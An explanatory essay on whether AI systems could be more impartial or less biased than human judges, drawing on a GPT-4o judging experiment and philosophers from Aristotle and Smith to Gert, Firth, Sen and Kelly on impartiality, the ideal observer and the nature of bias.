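# Whether AI systems could be superior to humans in respects other than intelligence, such as impartiality or freedom from bias

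## What it means to ask whether a machine could be better than people in something other than intelligence

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and people usually concern intelligence, such as which is better at playing chess, proving theorems or writing code. But people also differ in how fair, prejudiced, vain and selfish they are. Whether a machine could be better than people in these respects is a separate question from whether it could be more intelligent.

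One way to make the question concrete is to compare how a machine and human judges decide the same case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave a simulated appeal in a war crimes case to GPT-4o, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that OpenAI released in 2024. In an earlier experiment, 31 US federal judges had decided the same appeal. Across the four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same point of law. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how likeable the defendant was. The human judges followed precedent less closely and were influenced by sympathy for the defendant.

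The program followed the law more accurately than the professional judges did, but Posner and Saran do not conclude that it was the fairer judge. Law students in the same experiment made decisions similar to GPT-4o's, yet most people would agree that students are not qualified to be judges. It therefore remains open whether the program's accuracy made it a better judge or a worse one. Posner and Saran suspect that the answer depends less on progress in AI than on disputes about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries.

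### Verdicts, dispositions and character

Someone who calls the machine "the better judge" could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

One meaning of "better" is that the machine's answers are closer than people's to the correct ones over some set of cases. To check this, we need the cases and a standard of correctness. We don't need to know what goes on inside the machine, so even a printed table of answers could be better than people in this sense.

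Another is about dispositions. A disposition is a standing tendency to respond to some features of a case and ignore others, including in cases nobody has brought yet. It can be good or bad whether or not a particular verdict is correct. A judge who always favours her friends has a bad disposition even when her friend is in the right and she decides correctly. A scrupulous judge will convict an innocent man if the witnesses lie well enough. One can test for a disposition by changing one feature of a case, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the verdict changes. The four versions of the war crimes appeal were used for this purpose.

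The claim about character is the most demanding. We call a person just if she understands what fairness requires, cares about it and acts on it even when doing so is against her interests. A pair of scales weighs a rich man's gold and a poor man's gold alike, but we don't call the scales just, because they neither understand fairness nor care about it. A machine with a better character than people would need to do both, and a record of correct outputs doesn't by itself establish that it does.

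Posner and Saran's results are mainly evidence about dispositions, and they provide none about character. They cover only one appeal, one seemingly irrelevant feature, one model that is now old, and a few human judges. We could use them to judge the quality of the verdicts only after deciding whether sympathy for a defendant should count in this kind of appeal.

### What intelligence measures

None of these claims follows from a machine's being more intelligent, at least on the definitions that AI researchers commonly use. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected the definitions that psychologists had offered and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then put this into mathematics. An agent (a person, an animal, a program) sends actions to an environment, and the environment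 sends back observations together with a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One standard measure of its success, which Legg and Hutter use as a stepping stone to their own, is

V = (1/Γ) × E(γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in successive rounds, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over possible outcomes, and Γ is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which keeps the result on a fixed scale.

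Their example is a guessing game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and she keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are weighted, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes her guess. Intelligence here means learning which guess works best and making it.

The reward can depend on any outcome. An agent that hands out public housing could be rewarded for giving flats to the families in greatest need, or for giving them to its own cousins. If the two tasks are equally hard, an agent that quickly masters the second shows as much of this kind of intelligence as one that masters the first. The formula counts how much reward the agent receives and ignores who gains or loses along the way. The link between intelligence and fairness is therefore indirect. An agent that already aims to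 allocate housing fairly will do it better if it is good at predicting who needs what.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) similarly defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He deliberately distinguishes this from richer ideas of rationality under which some goals would be unreasonable in themselves. He needs the narrower definition for his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

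Superintelligence is the same kind of thing as ordinary intelligence, but much more of it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defines it as an intellect far better than even the most gifted people at almost everything, from science to dealing with others, and he includes "general wisdom" in the list. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community doesn't qualify either, because although it can do what no single scientist can, it isn't integrated enough to count as one intellect. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky grades machines within a single domain, from worse than most humans up to optimal. He reserves the word "superintelligent" for a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either far above all humans or optimal.

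If the "general wisdom" in the definition of superintelligence includes moral judgement, a superintelligence must be better than we are at judging, for example, which allocation of flats is fair. The definition doesn't require it to act fairly, because whether it would allocate the flats that way depends on its goals.

### The judge without passions

The wish for a judge free of human feeling is much older than computers. In *Politics* (book III, chapter 16), Aristotle sets out the case for being ruled by laws rather than by a man. The argument is that appetite and passion can corrupt even the best men once they hold power, whereas "law is reason without desire". He also considers the objection that a city should prefer a wise ruler to written rules, just as a sick man prefers a doctor to a textbook. The reply is that doctors have no reason to let friendship affect their treatment, while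 magistrates often act from spite and favouritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed his doctor would also prefer the textbook.

On this argument, law is superior because it has nothing to gain, regardless of how much knowledge it contains. Aristotle had presented the opposing objection in the previous chapter, that laws are written only in general terms and a person deliberates better about the particular case. In practice, someone with appetites also still had to read and apply the law. An AI judge is attractive partly because it seems to remove the need for that person, although people with appetites wrote the texts it learned from and chose how to train it.

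Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined an intelligence in the role that Aristotle had given to a text. In *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau (1762) asks who could discover the best rules for a nation, and answers that it would take "a superior intelligence beholding all the passions of men without experiencing any". This being would understand human nature completely but not share it. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to concern itself with ours. Rousseau concludes that only gods could give laws to men.

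The requirement that it be willing to concern itself with us is easy to pass over. A being without passions has no reason to cheat us. That alone gives it no reason to help us either, and Rousseau has to add the goodwill as a further condition. He also withholds power. Whoever drafts the laws should have no right to enact them, because until the people have voted freely there is no assurance that one will, however wise, agrees with the general will. Rousseau points to Lycurgus, who gave up the throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and to the Greek towns that brought in foreigners for the work. (A related figure in moral philosophy, the ideal observer, is an imagined judge with full information and no stake in the outcome, whose reactions are supposed to fix what is right.)

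Bostrom's 2003 paper applies this idea to machines. It argues that a superintelligence could outdo us at moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Where moral questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would reach them more accurately. We could even ask it to estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time with better memories. In the terms used above, this is a claim about verdicts. Bostrom treats dispositions separately, so goodwill is an extra condition, as it was for Rousseau. The designers would have to supply the machine's original motivations, and one danger he lists is that they might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

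In *Living with artificial intelligence* (2018), the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that, for safety's sake, we should want machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". They think it would be unwise to align powerful machines with the way people actually behave. People are tribal and easily ignore the suffering of strangers, and if we taught a machine that not all suffering matters, we couldn't trust it even if it belonged to our own tribe. Price and Vold see two difficulties. We would have to tell the machines what to look for while being confused about it ourselves, and if we succeeded, we might lose some of our freedom to run our own affairs. Their example is an AI that allocates resources in a health service. It might do so more fairly than people do, but senior doctors would lose some of their current discretion.

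A federal appellate judge has already consulted an AI model on whether installing a sunken trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026. Some judges and scholars think that consulting AI in this way could make rulings more objective, since evidence about what words ordinarily mean would leave judges fewer choices of their own. Pruss and Allen reject this view in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

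### Language models and effect sizes

Much of the experimental evidence on machine judgement comes from large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it also picks up traces of the writers' attitudes, because these help it predict their words.

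A model at this stage continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people, or other models following written guidelines, compare its answers, then adjust its weights to make the preferred kind more likely. Much of an assistant's manner comes from this later training, including its politeness and its tendency to avoid taking sides.

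A developer building a product on the model can then add a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's words to set a role, a tone or some rules. The prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights. The same weights can produce a stern examiner in one product and a patient tutor in another, so a test result describes the model and its prompt together. Most systems also choose their words partly at random, so careful experimenters ask the same question many times.

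Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o out of its rigidity by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of their study that the language model Claude drafted and they lightly edited, GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. The summary infers that the tendency lies deep in the model's architecture, but the attempts show only that a handful of instructions failed to change it. The cause could as easily be the training. Posner's own explanation in the University of Chicago Law School report points to training, since he says the models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions without exposure to the motives behind the decisions. If he is right, different training might change how a model judges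 cases.

Researchers often report the results of such experiments as an effect size, most commonly Cohen's d. This is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values scatter around their average. Suppose that judges sentence likeable defendants to 60 months on average and unlikeable ones to 66, with a standard deviation of 12 months in each group. Then d is 6/12, or 0.5. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who introduced the measure, suggested as a rule of thumb that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the sentences in each group follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 per cent of the unlikeable defendants get longer sentences than the average likeable one.

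Dividing by the standard deviation matters when one of the judges is a machine, because a model that gives almost the same sentence every time has a tiny standard deviation. If that standard deviation is only 2 months, the same gap of 6 months yields a d of 3. The machine then looks six times as biased as the human judge, even though the unlikeable defendant serves the same extra half-year in both cases. Anyone comparing people with machines should therefore look at the raw difference as well.

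### Better in one respect and better overall

Even if the evidence showed that a machine was less swayed by charm than any human judge, that wouldn't prove it was the better judge overall. It would be better overall if it were also at least as good in every other respect that matters. Otherwise somebody has to weigh the respects against each other, and the result can depend on the weights. For example, suppose a human judge scores 6 for consistency and 8 for mercy, and a program scores 9 and 4. If the two qualities count equally, the human wins by 14 to 13, but if consistency counts double, the program wins by 22 to 20.

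A single trait may produce both a strength and a weakness. A judge who is unaffected by any detail about the defendant is safe from flattery, but for the same reason may miss a detail that ought to soften the sentence. Bostrom likewise argues that artificial minds may easily avoid some human errors and biases while being prone to mistakes "that not even the most hapless human would make". Consistency also does not guarantee freedom from bias. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* reports that when several language models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases, they varied less than human jurors and had a higher threshold for convicting, but showed the same psychological biases.

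In his lecture, Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. The question is persuasive only if experienced judges depart from the rules for good reasons. The summary of the GPT-4o study largely assumes that they do. It treats these departures as essential features of judging, not flaws, because experienced judges often make them. But long practice can entrench bad habits as well as good ones, and favouring likeable defendants could be either, so one would have to examine the reasons for each kind of departure. Someone who did so and decided that likeability should never count could accept that GPT-4o was the better judge in that respect and still oppose making it a judge, for instance because, as Posner also argued, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

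## Impartiality, and whether more of it is always better

In the war crimes appeal, the defendant's likeability made no difference to GPT-4o's verdict. That looks like impartiality, but calling a judge impartial tells us little unless we specify between whom and in what respect.

The moral philosopher Bernard Gert defines impartiality relative to both a group and a respect. In *Impartiality* (Gert 2005), a person A is impartial in respect R toward a group G when A's conduct in that respect does not depend at all on which members of G gain or lose by it. Gert gives the example of a teacher who marks exams without regard to whose they are but calls on boys more often than girls. She is impartial toward her pupils in marking but not in running the discussion, so there is no single answer to whether she is impartial.

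Suppose an examiner likes long answers. Asha and Ben make the same four correct points, Asha in 300 words and Ben in 900, and the examiner gives Asha 12 marks and Ben 15. If we swapped the names on the scripts, the longer one would still get 15, and Asha would benefit. The examiner is impartial between the candidates because her marks don't depend on which of them gains. But she is still a biased marker, because she consistently favours longer answers when the marking scheme gives marks for correct points regardless of length.

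The verdict may change if we divide the candidates into wordy and concise ones. Gert describes two baseball umpires who are both impartial between the teams, but one enjoys high-scoring games and the other low-scoring ones, so they call some borderline pitches differently. He counts the first as partial toward batters and the second as partial toward pitchers. By the same reasoning, our examiner is partial toward wordy candidates, even if she has never thought of them as a group.

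The examiner might object that she responds to the script and doesn't care who benefits. In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker describes Ivan, who has to reward people in proportion to their contribution to a joint project. Among the reasonable readings of "contribution", he picks one that ranks strength above planning, because he likes strong people more than clever ones. He is plainly playing favourites, and so is the examiner if she rewards length because she likes the sort of person who writes at length. If she merely mistakes length for knowledge, concise candidates lose just as many marks, but the cause is an error about what makes a good answer. With a machine, we can often measure that marks rise with length and still not know which explanation is closer to the truth.

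### Consistency, indifference, neutrality and equal concern

Gert thinks it is a mistake to describe impartiality as treating like cases alike, as people often do. He imagines a baseball umpire who changes the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count against the batter, every three innings without caring which team this helps. The umpire is inconsistent and bad at his job, but he is impartial between the teams. A person can also be consistent and partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a racist who holds that the well-being of one race matters less than that of others, applies this in every case and thinks that everyone ought to agree, including the people it harms.

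Impartiality is also compatible with caring a great deal or not at all. The encyclopedia describes a professor with five children who is on a hiring committee. She is impartial among her children in the care she gives them and impartial among the job candidates, though merit matters only for the candidates. The encyclopedia also describes a serial killer who chooses victims for their resemblance to a celebrity. He is impartial with respect to their jobs and religions, but cares about none of the victims.

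Impartiality is also different from neutrality between opinions. An impartial judge can find entirely for one side, because impartiality only limits what may influence her decision. Suppose two neighbours ask a chatbot which of them owes the other money, and the documents plainly show the answer. If the chatbot replies that there are good points on both sides, its neutrality helps the debtor.

Equal concern for everyone is a much stronger requirement than impartiality as Gert defines it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Under Gert's definition, an examiner can be impartial among her candidates without taking any interest in their lives. Equal concern also doesn't always mean equal treatment. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent,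 would treat them all equally, but not *as equals*, because it would ignore what each of them deserved.

Gert doubts that anyone could meet the demand for equal concern in practice. A person can avoid deceiving anyone, but nobody can relieve everyone's pain, so anyone who relieves pain has to choose whose. He therefore thinks morality requires us to be impartial only about whether and when we break moral rules, such as those against killing, deceiving and breaking promises.

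### Why a random number generator is a poor judge

A random number generator that assigned exam marks would fully satisfy Gert's definition of impartiality, because its marks wouldn't depend on who gains, however we group the candidates. But it would be useless as an examiner, because its marks wouldn't depend on the candidates' answers either.

The encyclopedia makes the same point with an example about a family heirloom. A father has promised the heirloom to his son Phil several times, but he tosses a coin to decide whether Phil or his other son, Bill, will inherit it. Choosing this way is impartial between the sons, but it ignores the promise.

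Impartiality keeps certain influences out of a decision, but good judgement also depends on the right influences, and someone has to specify which those are. Hooker includes this requirement in his account of impartiality, on which applying a rule impartially means being guided only by the distinctions the rule treats as relevant. The random number generator and the examiner who likes long answers both fail that test. Gert's narrower sense has the advantage of separating two faults that need different remedies, favouring Ben and misreading the marking scheme.

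Sometimes a lottery is the right procedure, most obviously when the claims are equal. The philosopher John Taurek went further and argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, because going straight to the five gives the one no chance. Most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think it obvious that the lifeguard should save the five, but both sides regard themselves as impartial.

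Gert thinks such disagreements are normal, because impartial people who know all the same facts can still rank harms differently. One may fear pain more than disability, for example, while another fears disability more. If impartiality guaranteed agreement, he points out, every split decision of the US Supreme Court would prove that at least one fully informed and clear-headed justice was partial. For the same reason, two perfectly impartial machines might disagree about a criminal sentence, and we would need something other than impartiality to choose between them.

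### The impartial spectator and the ideal observer

Philosophers have tried to describe a judge who has everything the random number generator lacks. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith thought we can't assess our own motives from where we naturally stand, so we step back and imagine how a fair and impartial spectator would see them. He describes this as dividing himself into two people, the judge and the person judged.

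Smith's spectator has feelings. He puts himself in the place of the person who acted, and approves if he can share the passions that moved that person. According to Smith, we learn to do this from others, and someone who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than he could judge his own face without a mirror. *Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, a 2016 article, treats impartiality in Smith as a virtue that, like patience, can always be improved. On this reading, a machine could be more impartial than we are without being perfectly impartial.

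In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe this observer as omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. They propose software that would advise people according to each user's own values, and they expect it to be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

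### How a present AI system compares with Firth's observer

*Omniscient* means knowing every fact that isn't itself a moral one. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that Firth couldn't limit this to the morally relevant facts, because he would then have needed a view of morality before he had defined it. A large language model is trained on far more writing than anyone could read, so its general knowledge comes closer to that of Firth's observer than any person's does. But its information about a particular case may be limited to what somebody typed in. If a tenant asks whether her eviction is fair and leaves out the unpaid rent, the model's answer won't take it into account.

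Firth required *omnipercipience*, the ability to imagine all the facts, alternatives and consequences at once. A model can process a long case file in one go, which a human judge can't. It is much less clear whether the model imagines anything in doing so, such as what eviction would be like for a tenant's children.

AI systems have a better claim to be *disinterested*, which for Firth means having no particular interests. A language model has no financial needs and no relatives who could be affected by its judgment. Liu (2023), in *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors*, objects that people design these systems and that the design benefits some groups and disadvantages others, whether or not anyone intends it. The objection shows that a system can serve someone else's interests even if it has none of its own. For example, a retailer can write a system prompt telling a shopping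 assistant to promote the retailer's own brand, even though the assistant gains nothing from a sale.

The claim to be *dispassionate*, or incapable of any emotion, is similar. Even if a model feels nothing, it learned from the writing of people who did, and Liu warns that human prejudice can enter a machine this way. A clerk who calmly copies out a furious judge's verdicts doesn't make them any better.

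Present systems are not *consistent*, at least in Firth's strict sense of always reacting in exactly the same way to the same act. The wording of a question and the randomness in a model's choice of words can both change its answer. A developer can remove the randomness, but it is harder to settle what counts as the same act. As Liu notes, the philosopher Jonathan Harrison objected to Firth that any two acts differ in some way. We therefore have to decide which differences should matter before we can call a judge inconsistent.

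Finally, a language model isn't *normal* in Firth's sense of being like an ordinary human in every other way. It has no body, had no childhood, and has never had to live with a decision it made.

Firth avoids a contradiction between "dispassionate" and "normal" by requiring the observer to be normal only in the respects that the other five features leave open. A tension remains, because the theory defines right and wrong by the observer's reactions, and it is hard to see how a being without emotions would react. The philosopher Richard Brandt took the reaction to be a feeling of approval, in which case the observer must have at least one feeling. If the reaction is instead an unemotional belief that the act is wrong, the theory is circular, because it explains wrongness by a belief about wrongness. Brandt also doubted whether a purely disinterested being would support a moral system at all.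 Rousseau had met that difficulty by giving his superior intelligence goodwill as well as freedom from passion.

One solution is to exclude only the emotions that distort judgement, such as spite, and let the observer keep compassion. That would bring Firth's observer close to Smith's spectator. But somebody would have to use moral judgement to decide which emotions distort. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that emotions matter for the function they serve, which software might perform better. Fear, for instance, draws our attention to danger, and a program could flag the danger without being afraid.

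A language model combines the two features in a way that Firth didn't foresee. It may have no feelings, but it is trained to produce the reactions that people normally have, so it can reliably condemn cruelty without being upset by it. This might make it useful for reporting human reactions, but it is harder to see how it could replace them as the standard, because those reactions came from people who did have feelings.

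### Whether a machine trained on human text is an outsider

A judge can be impartial among the members of a group while ignoring everyone outside it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls this closed impartiality. His main example is the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. Nobody behind the veil knows whether she is rich, so nobody can argue for the interests of the rich. But they all know that they belong to the same society, and Sen objects that the procedure does little to expose prejudices they share. Open impartiality requires giving adequate attention to the views of outsiders too. Sen finds the idea in Adam Smith, who wanted us to look at our conduct as other people would see it.

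Not everyone accepts this contrast. *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) defends Rawls, arguing that his theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. Rawls also imagined a second veil of ignorance for representatives of different societies. Fraser (2014), in *Distant voices*, agrees that hearing from people far away guards against parochialism, but thinks that Sen reads Smith one-sidedly and wavers between essentialism and cultural relativism. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account* compares Sen's spectator to Smith's "man without", an outside onlooker, and distinguishes him from the "man within", the imagined judge in our conscience. If a court consulted an AI system, the system would be a "man without" in this sense.

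How much of an outsider a language model would be depends on the group. Suppose two families in a village are quarrelling over a well. The model belongs to neither family and has learned something about how people in many other places settle such quarrels, so it does bring in views from outside the village. Its position is less clear in a dispute that divides a whole country. People who write a lot in widely used languages supply much of the training text, and the developer's guidelines then shape the model's answers. Millions of people who write little may have very little influence on it. Sen asks for *adequate* attention to outsiders, and including their words in the training data doesn't guarantee that.

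If the group is humanity, the model looks more like an insider, because people wrote nearly everything it learned about what we owe to pigs. People disagree about whether favouring our own species is a prejudice, and the British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it wasn't. More impartiality won't settle the matter. Gert points out that being impartial presupposes a group to be impartial toward, so it makes no sense to look for an impartial method of choosing the group.

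We can test part of this. We could describe a dispute over a river between two countries, swap the countries' names, and ask the model about both versions in both languages. If its answers depended on the facts and not the names, that would be good evidence that it was impartial between those countries. The test would not reveal bias from assumptions that both countries share.

### One thought too many

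In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which you can rescue either Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book that will improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid, but not both. Godwin said you should rescue the archbishop, even if the chambermaid is your wife or mother. He asked, "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", to overturn the truth about whose life is worth more?

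Williams discussed a similar rescue, in which a man can save only one of two people and one of them is his wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* quotes his comment that the wife might have hoped her husband's motive would simply be that she was his wife. In Williams's view, the husband has had one thought too many if he also reflects that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations.

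Williams objects to the reflective husband's reason for saving his wife, not to the choice itself, which an unreflective husband would also make. Williams thought that people's deepest attachments make their lives worth living and don't need to be justified by an impartial theory. A machine that always recommended the right rescue could therefore still misunderstand why it was right.

Some of Williams's allies go further. The philosopher Troy Jollimore, according to Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019), argues that the husband should think of nothing but his wife. Raja Halwani replies that the thought of her should move him without shutting out every other thought. Halwani seems right, because a man who could think only of his wife might climb over a drowning child to reach her.

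Impartiality can also be a problem in friendship and parenthood. Most people would think it monstrous for parents to regard their own child as just one among millions. Hooker describes how you would act if equal concern for everyone decided everything you did. You would give away both kidneys and your heart if that saved three strangers, and send your employer's money to Oxfam if you could get away with it. You might also spend every free evening raising money for the very poor, because each evening might do more good that way than if you saw your friends, and you would eventually lose those friends.

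Hooker doesn't think this permits unlimited favouritism. In his view, you may give a benefit to your child even when a stranger would gain somewhat more from it, but you may not give your mother one more minute of happy life when you could give a stranger ten more years. He admits there is a large grey area between such cases.

### The reply from the impartial standpoint

Defenders of impartiality can accept most of this. Hooker answers that we can choose moral rules impartially without choosing rules that tell people to be impartial all the time. For example, the rule that parents should look after their own children first favours no child in particular, since each child with parents benefits from it in the same way, and people who didn't know which family they would be born into might well choose it. Peter Railton argues similarly, for those who judge acts by their results, that someone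 who wants the best outcome for everybody will often do better by having close friends and rarely thinking about everybody. Cottingham (1998), in *Impartiality*, adds that the Kantian tradition, which bases impartiality on equal respect for persons, tends to leave open how much partiality to allow. Aristotelians defend partiality more directly, as part of virtues such as friendship.

This reply deals fairly well with the case of the drowning wife, because her husband doesn't have to think about the justification while he is in the water, or ever. It does less well if the facts change. Suppose researchers found that children did slightly better when strangers raised them in well-run nurseries. The impartial case for the parental rule would then be weaker. A partialist, who thinks some favouritism needs no impartial backing, would say that a father still had exactly the same reason to bring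 up his daughter, because she is his daughter.

Some of the arguments for human partiality don't carry over to machines. Hooker says that partiality is probably so deep in our genes that each generation would have to stamp it out again, with great effort and sacrifice, and that personal relationships are a central part of a good life. James Griffin similarly wrote that moral norms "are cut to fit agents like us". An AI system that has no family, and whose makers can retrain it, can't use these arguments to justify having favourites of its own.

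When an AI system gives advice, however, it can treat the people it advises impartially without telling them to be impartial themselves. If a father asks whether he may rescue his own daughter before a stranger's child, the system can say yes, and give every other father the same answer. If it told him to save the stranger's child because she was likely to become a great surgeon, it would be imposing Godwin's standard on him.

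### The buyer's agent and the arbitrator

Some jobs require an AI to be partial. Suppose an AI agent is negotiating the price of a used van for a buyer who will pay up to £9,000, while the seller will accept anything from £7,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and at £8,000 they share the gain equally. An agent that aimed for £8,000 because that price is fair might be giving away money the buyer could have kept. Hooker quotes the philosopher John Cottingham, who says a judge must not decide a case in her cousin's favour because what she is handing out isn't hers, and she holds it in trust. That is also a reason for the agent not to be generous to the seller, since the money belongs to the buyer.

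The agent's loyalty has limits. Gert allows someone to break a moral rule only if she would be willing for everyone to know that they, too, may break it in the same circumstances. The agent can keep the £9,000 ceiling to itself without breaking any rule, and negotiations would go on much as before if everyone knew agents did this. Inventing a rival seller with a cheaper van would break the rule against deception, and if everyone knew agents were free to do it, nobody would believe them when they mentioned a rival offer. So the agent should be partial in bargaining but impartial in whom it refuses to deceive. Gert's definition allows this because these are different respects.

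Loyalty also should not affect what the agent believes. Some philosophers think that a good friend judges us more kindly than the evidence warrants. A negotiator who judged a buyer this way would overrate her position and give her bad advice.

Now suppose that the gearbox fails a week after the sale, the buyer says that the seller hid the fault, and a second AI system arbitrates. It may be the same model with a different system prompt. The arbitrator has to be impartial between the buyer and the seller. It also has to look at the evidence, because splitting every repair bill evenly would be impartial but would ignore who was at fault.

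We could test both systems by swapping the parties. The arbitrator's award should still follow the facts, whoever they now favour, while the agent should change sides with its client. If the agent bargained equally hard for both parties, it would fail the buyer, although we want that even-handedness from the arbitrator. A single impartiality score for the underlying model would therefore be a poor guide to how well it would do either job.

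The case gets harder if the seller is a pensioner negotiating for himself. From an impartial standpoint, we can approve of loyal agents when each side has one, but that defence is weaker when only the buyer has one. Making her agent less loyal would help the pensioner but harm the buyer, who engaged it to act for her. Giving the pensioner his own agent avoids this, provided the two agents are about equally capable. If his is much weaker, he may still get a bad price, even if both agents are perfectly loyal and the arbitrator is perfectly impartial.

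## What counts as bias, and why no judge is free of all of it

The examiner who favoured long answers was biased only because her marking scheme ignored length. If the scheme had also rewarded fullness, the same marks might have been right. So we couldn't have found the bias by studying her marks without the scheme.

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) develops a general account of bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A basketball referee who guesses at difficult fouls, blaming the attacker one time and the defender the next, makes many mistakes, but they follow no pattern, so on Kelly's account he is incompetent but not biased. If his guesses regularly hurt the visiting team, he is biased, because they depart systematically from the norm of impartiality between the teams.

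Kelly's account covers objects as well as people. A bent coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time is biased because it departs from the standard set by a fair coin, but calling it biased is not a criticism. Kelly therefore distinguishes a neutral sense of "bias" from a pejorative one, which applies to departures from norms that really bind us. Berker (2025) argues against positing the neutral sense in *Comments on Kelly*, and Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025).

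If Kelly is right, "unbiased" is an incomplete description until we name the norm. For example, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program for the initial screening of applicants. Its author had carefully analysed how the staff made these choices. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European-sounding names. It may have copied the staff's decisions very well, but it was biased as a judge of who would make a good doctor, and so were the staff.

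People also disagree about which norms apply. Kelly includes a norm of truth, so someone whose beliefs are systematically false counts as biased even if the evidence supports them. A reviewer of *Bias* objects that people who once believed the sun goes round the earth were following their evidence, and that being misled isn't the same as being biased. This disagreement matters in practice for machines. In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson imagines a programmer who goes to a public library to gather data on who is good with computers, on a day when teenagers happen to be teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. A program trained on this data will underrate old people. A retired engineer could lose a job because of it, even though the program fits its evidence perfectly.

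The reviewer also objects that Kelly's account counts too many things as biases. Someone who always makes the same slip in long division departs systematically from a standard, but we would call him bad at long division, not biased. The same goes for a referee who always blames the attacker when the defender was at fault, but does so equally for both teams. Kelly replies that he is sharpening a useful concept, not recording every use of an ordinary word. The reviewer thinks he has moved too far from ordinary usage, which is a fair complaint about the word "bias". The complaint matters less for comparing judges, because a defendant serves the same extra year whether his judge disliked him or misread a table.

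### Why a learner needs assumptions

Computer scientists use "bias" for something every learner needs. Suppose a program has to use a town's past decisions to learn when the town waives parking fines. Each case is described by three yes-or-no facts: whether there was a medical emergency, whether this was the driver's first offence, and whether a branch hid the sign. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of case. A rule assigns "waive" or "refuse" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

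Now the program gets the town's decisions on six of the eight kinds. Only four of the 256 rules match all six decisions, one for each way of deciding the two remaining kinds. For each remaining kind, two of these rules give "waive" and two give "refuse", so the six decisions favor neither answer, however thoroughly the program analyzes them.

The program can go further only if it favors some rules over others on a basis other than the data. It might assume that an extra excuse never counts against a driver. Suppose the town waived the fine for a driver whose only excuse was an emergency. The program can then predict a waiver in the two unseen cases, where the driver had an emergency and a first offence, with or without a hidden sign. Such an assumption is called an *inductive bias*. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) recounts the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument that a learning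 algorithm can't make any useful predictions about new cases without one. The assumption about excuses may still be false. The town might send first offenders on a safety course and never waive their fines.

Human perception works similarly. The image on the retina is flat and fits many arrangements of objects, so the visual system relies on built-in assumptions, such as that light comes from above. That is why we see some shaded circles on a page as bumps and others as hollows. Johnson points out that a deep-sea creature whose light came from cracks in the sea floor would need the opposite assumption and would see the bumps as hollows.

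A judge with no biases in this sense could not decide any case that differed from the ones already settled, so freedom from *every* bias is an incoherent ideal for anyone who has to learn from experience. But prejudice isn't inevitable, because the assumptions a learner needs can be harmless. Assuming that extra excuses don't hurt a person's case, for example, will work as well as many prejudiced assumptions.

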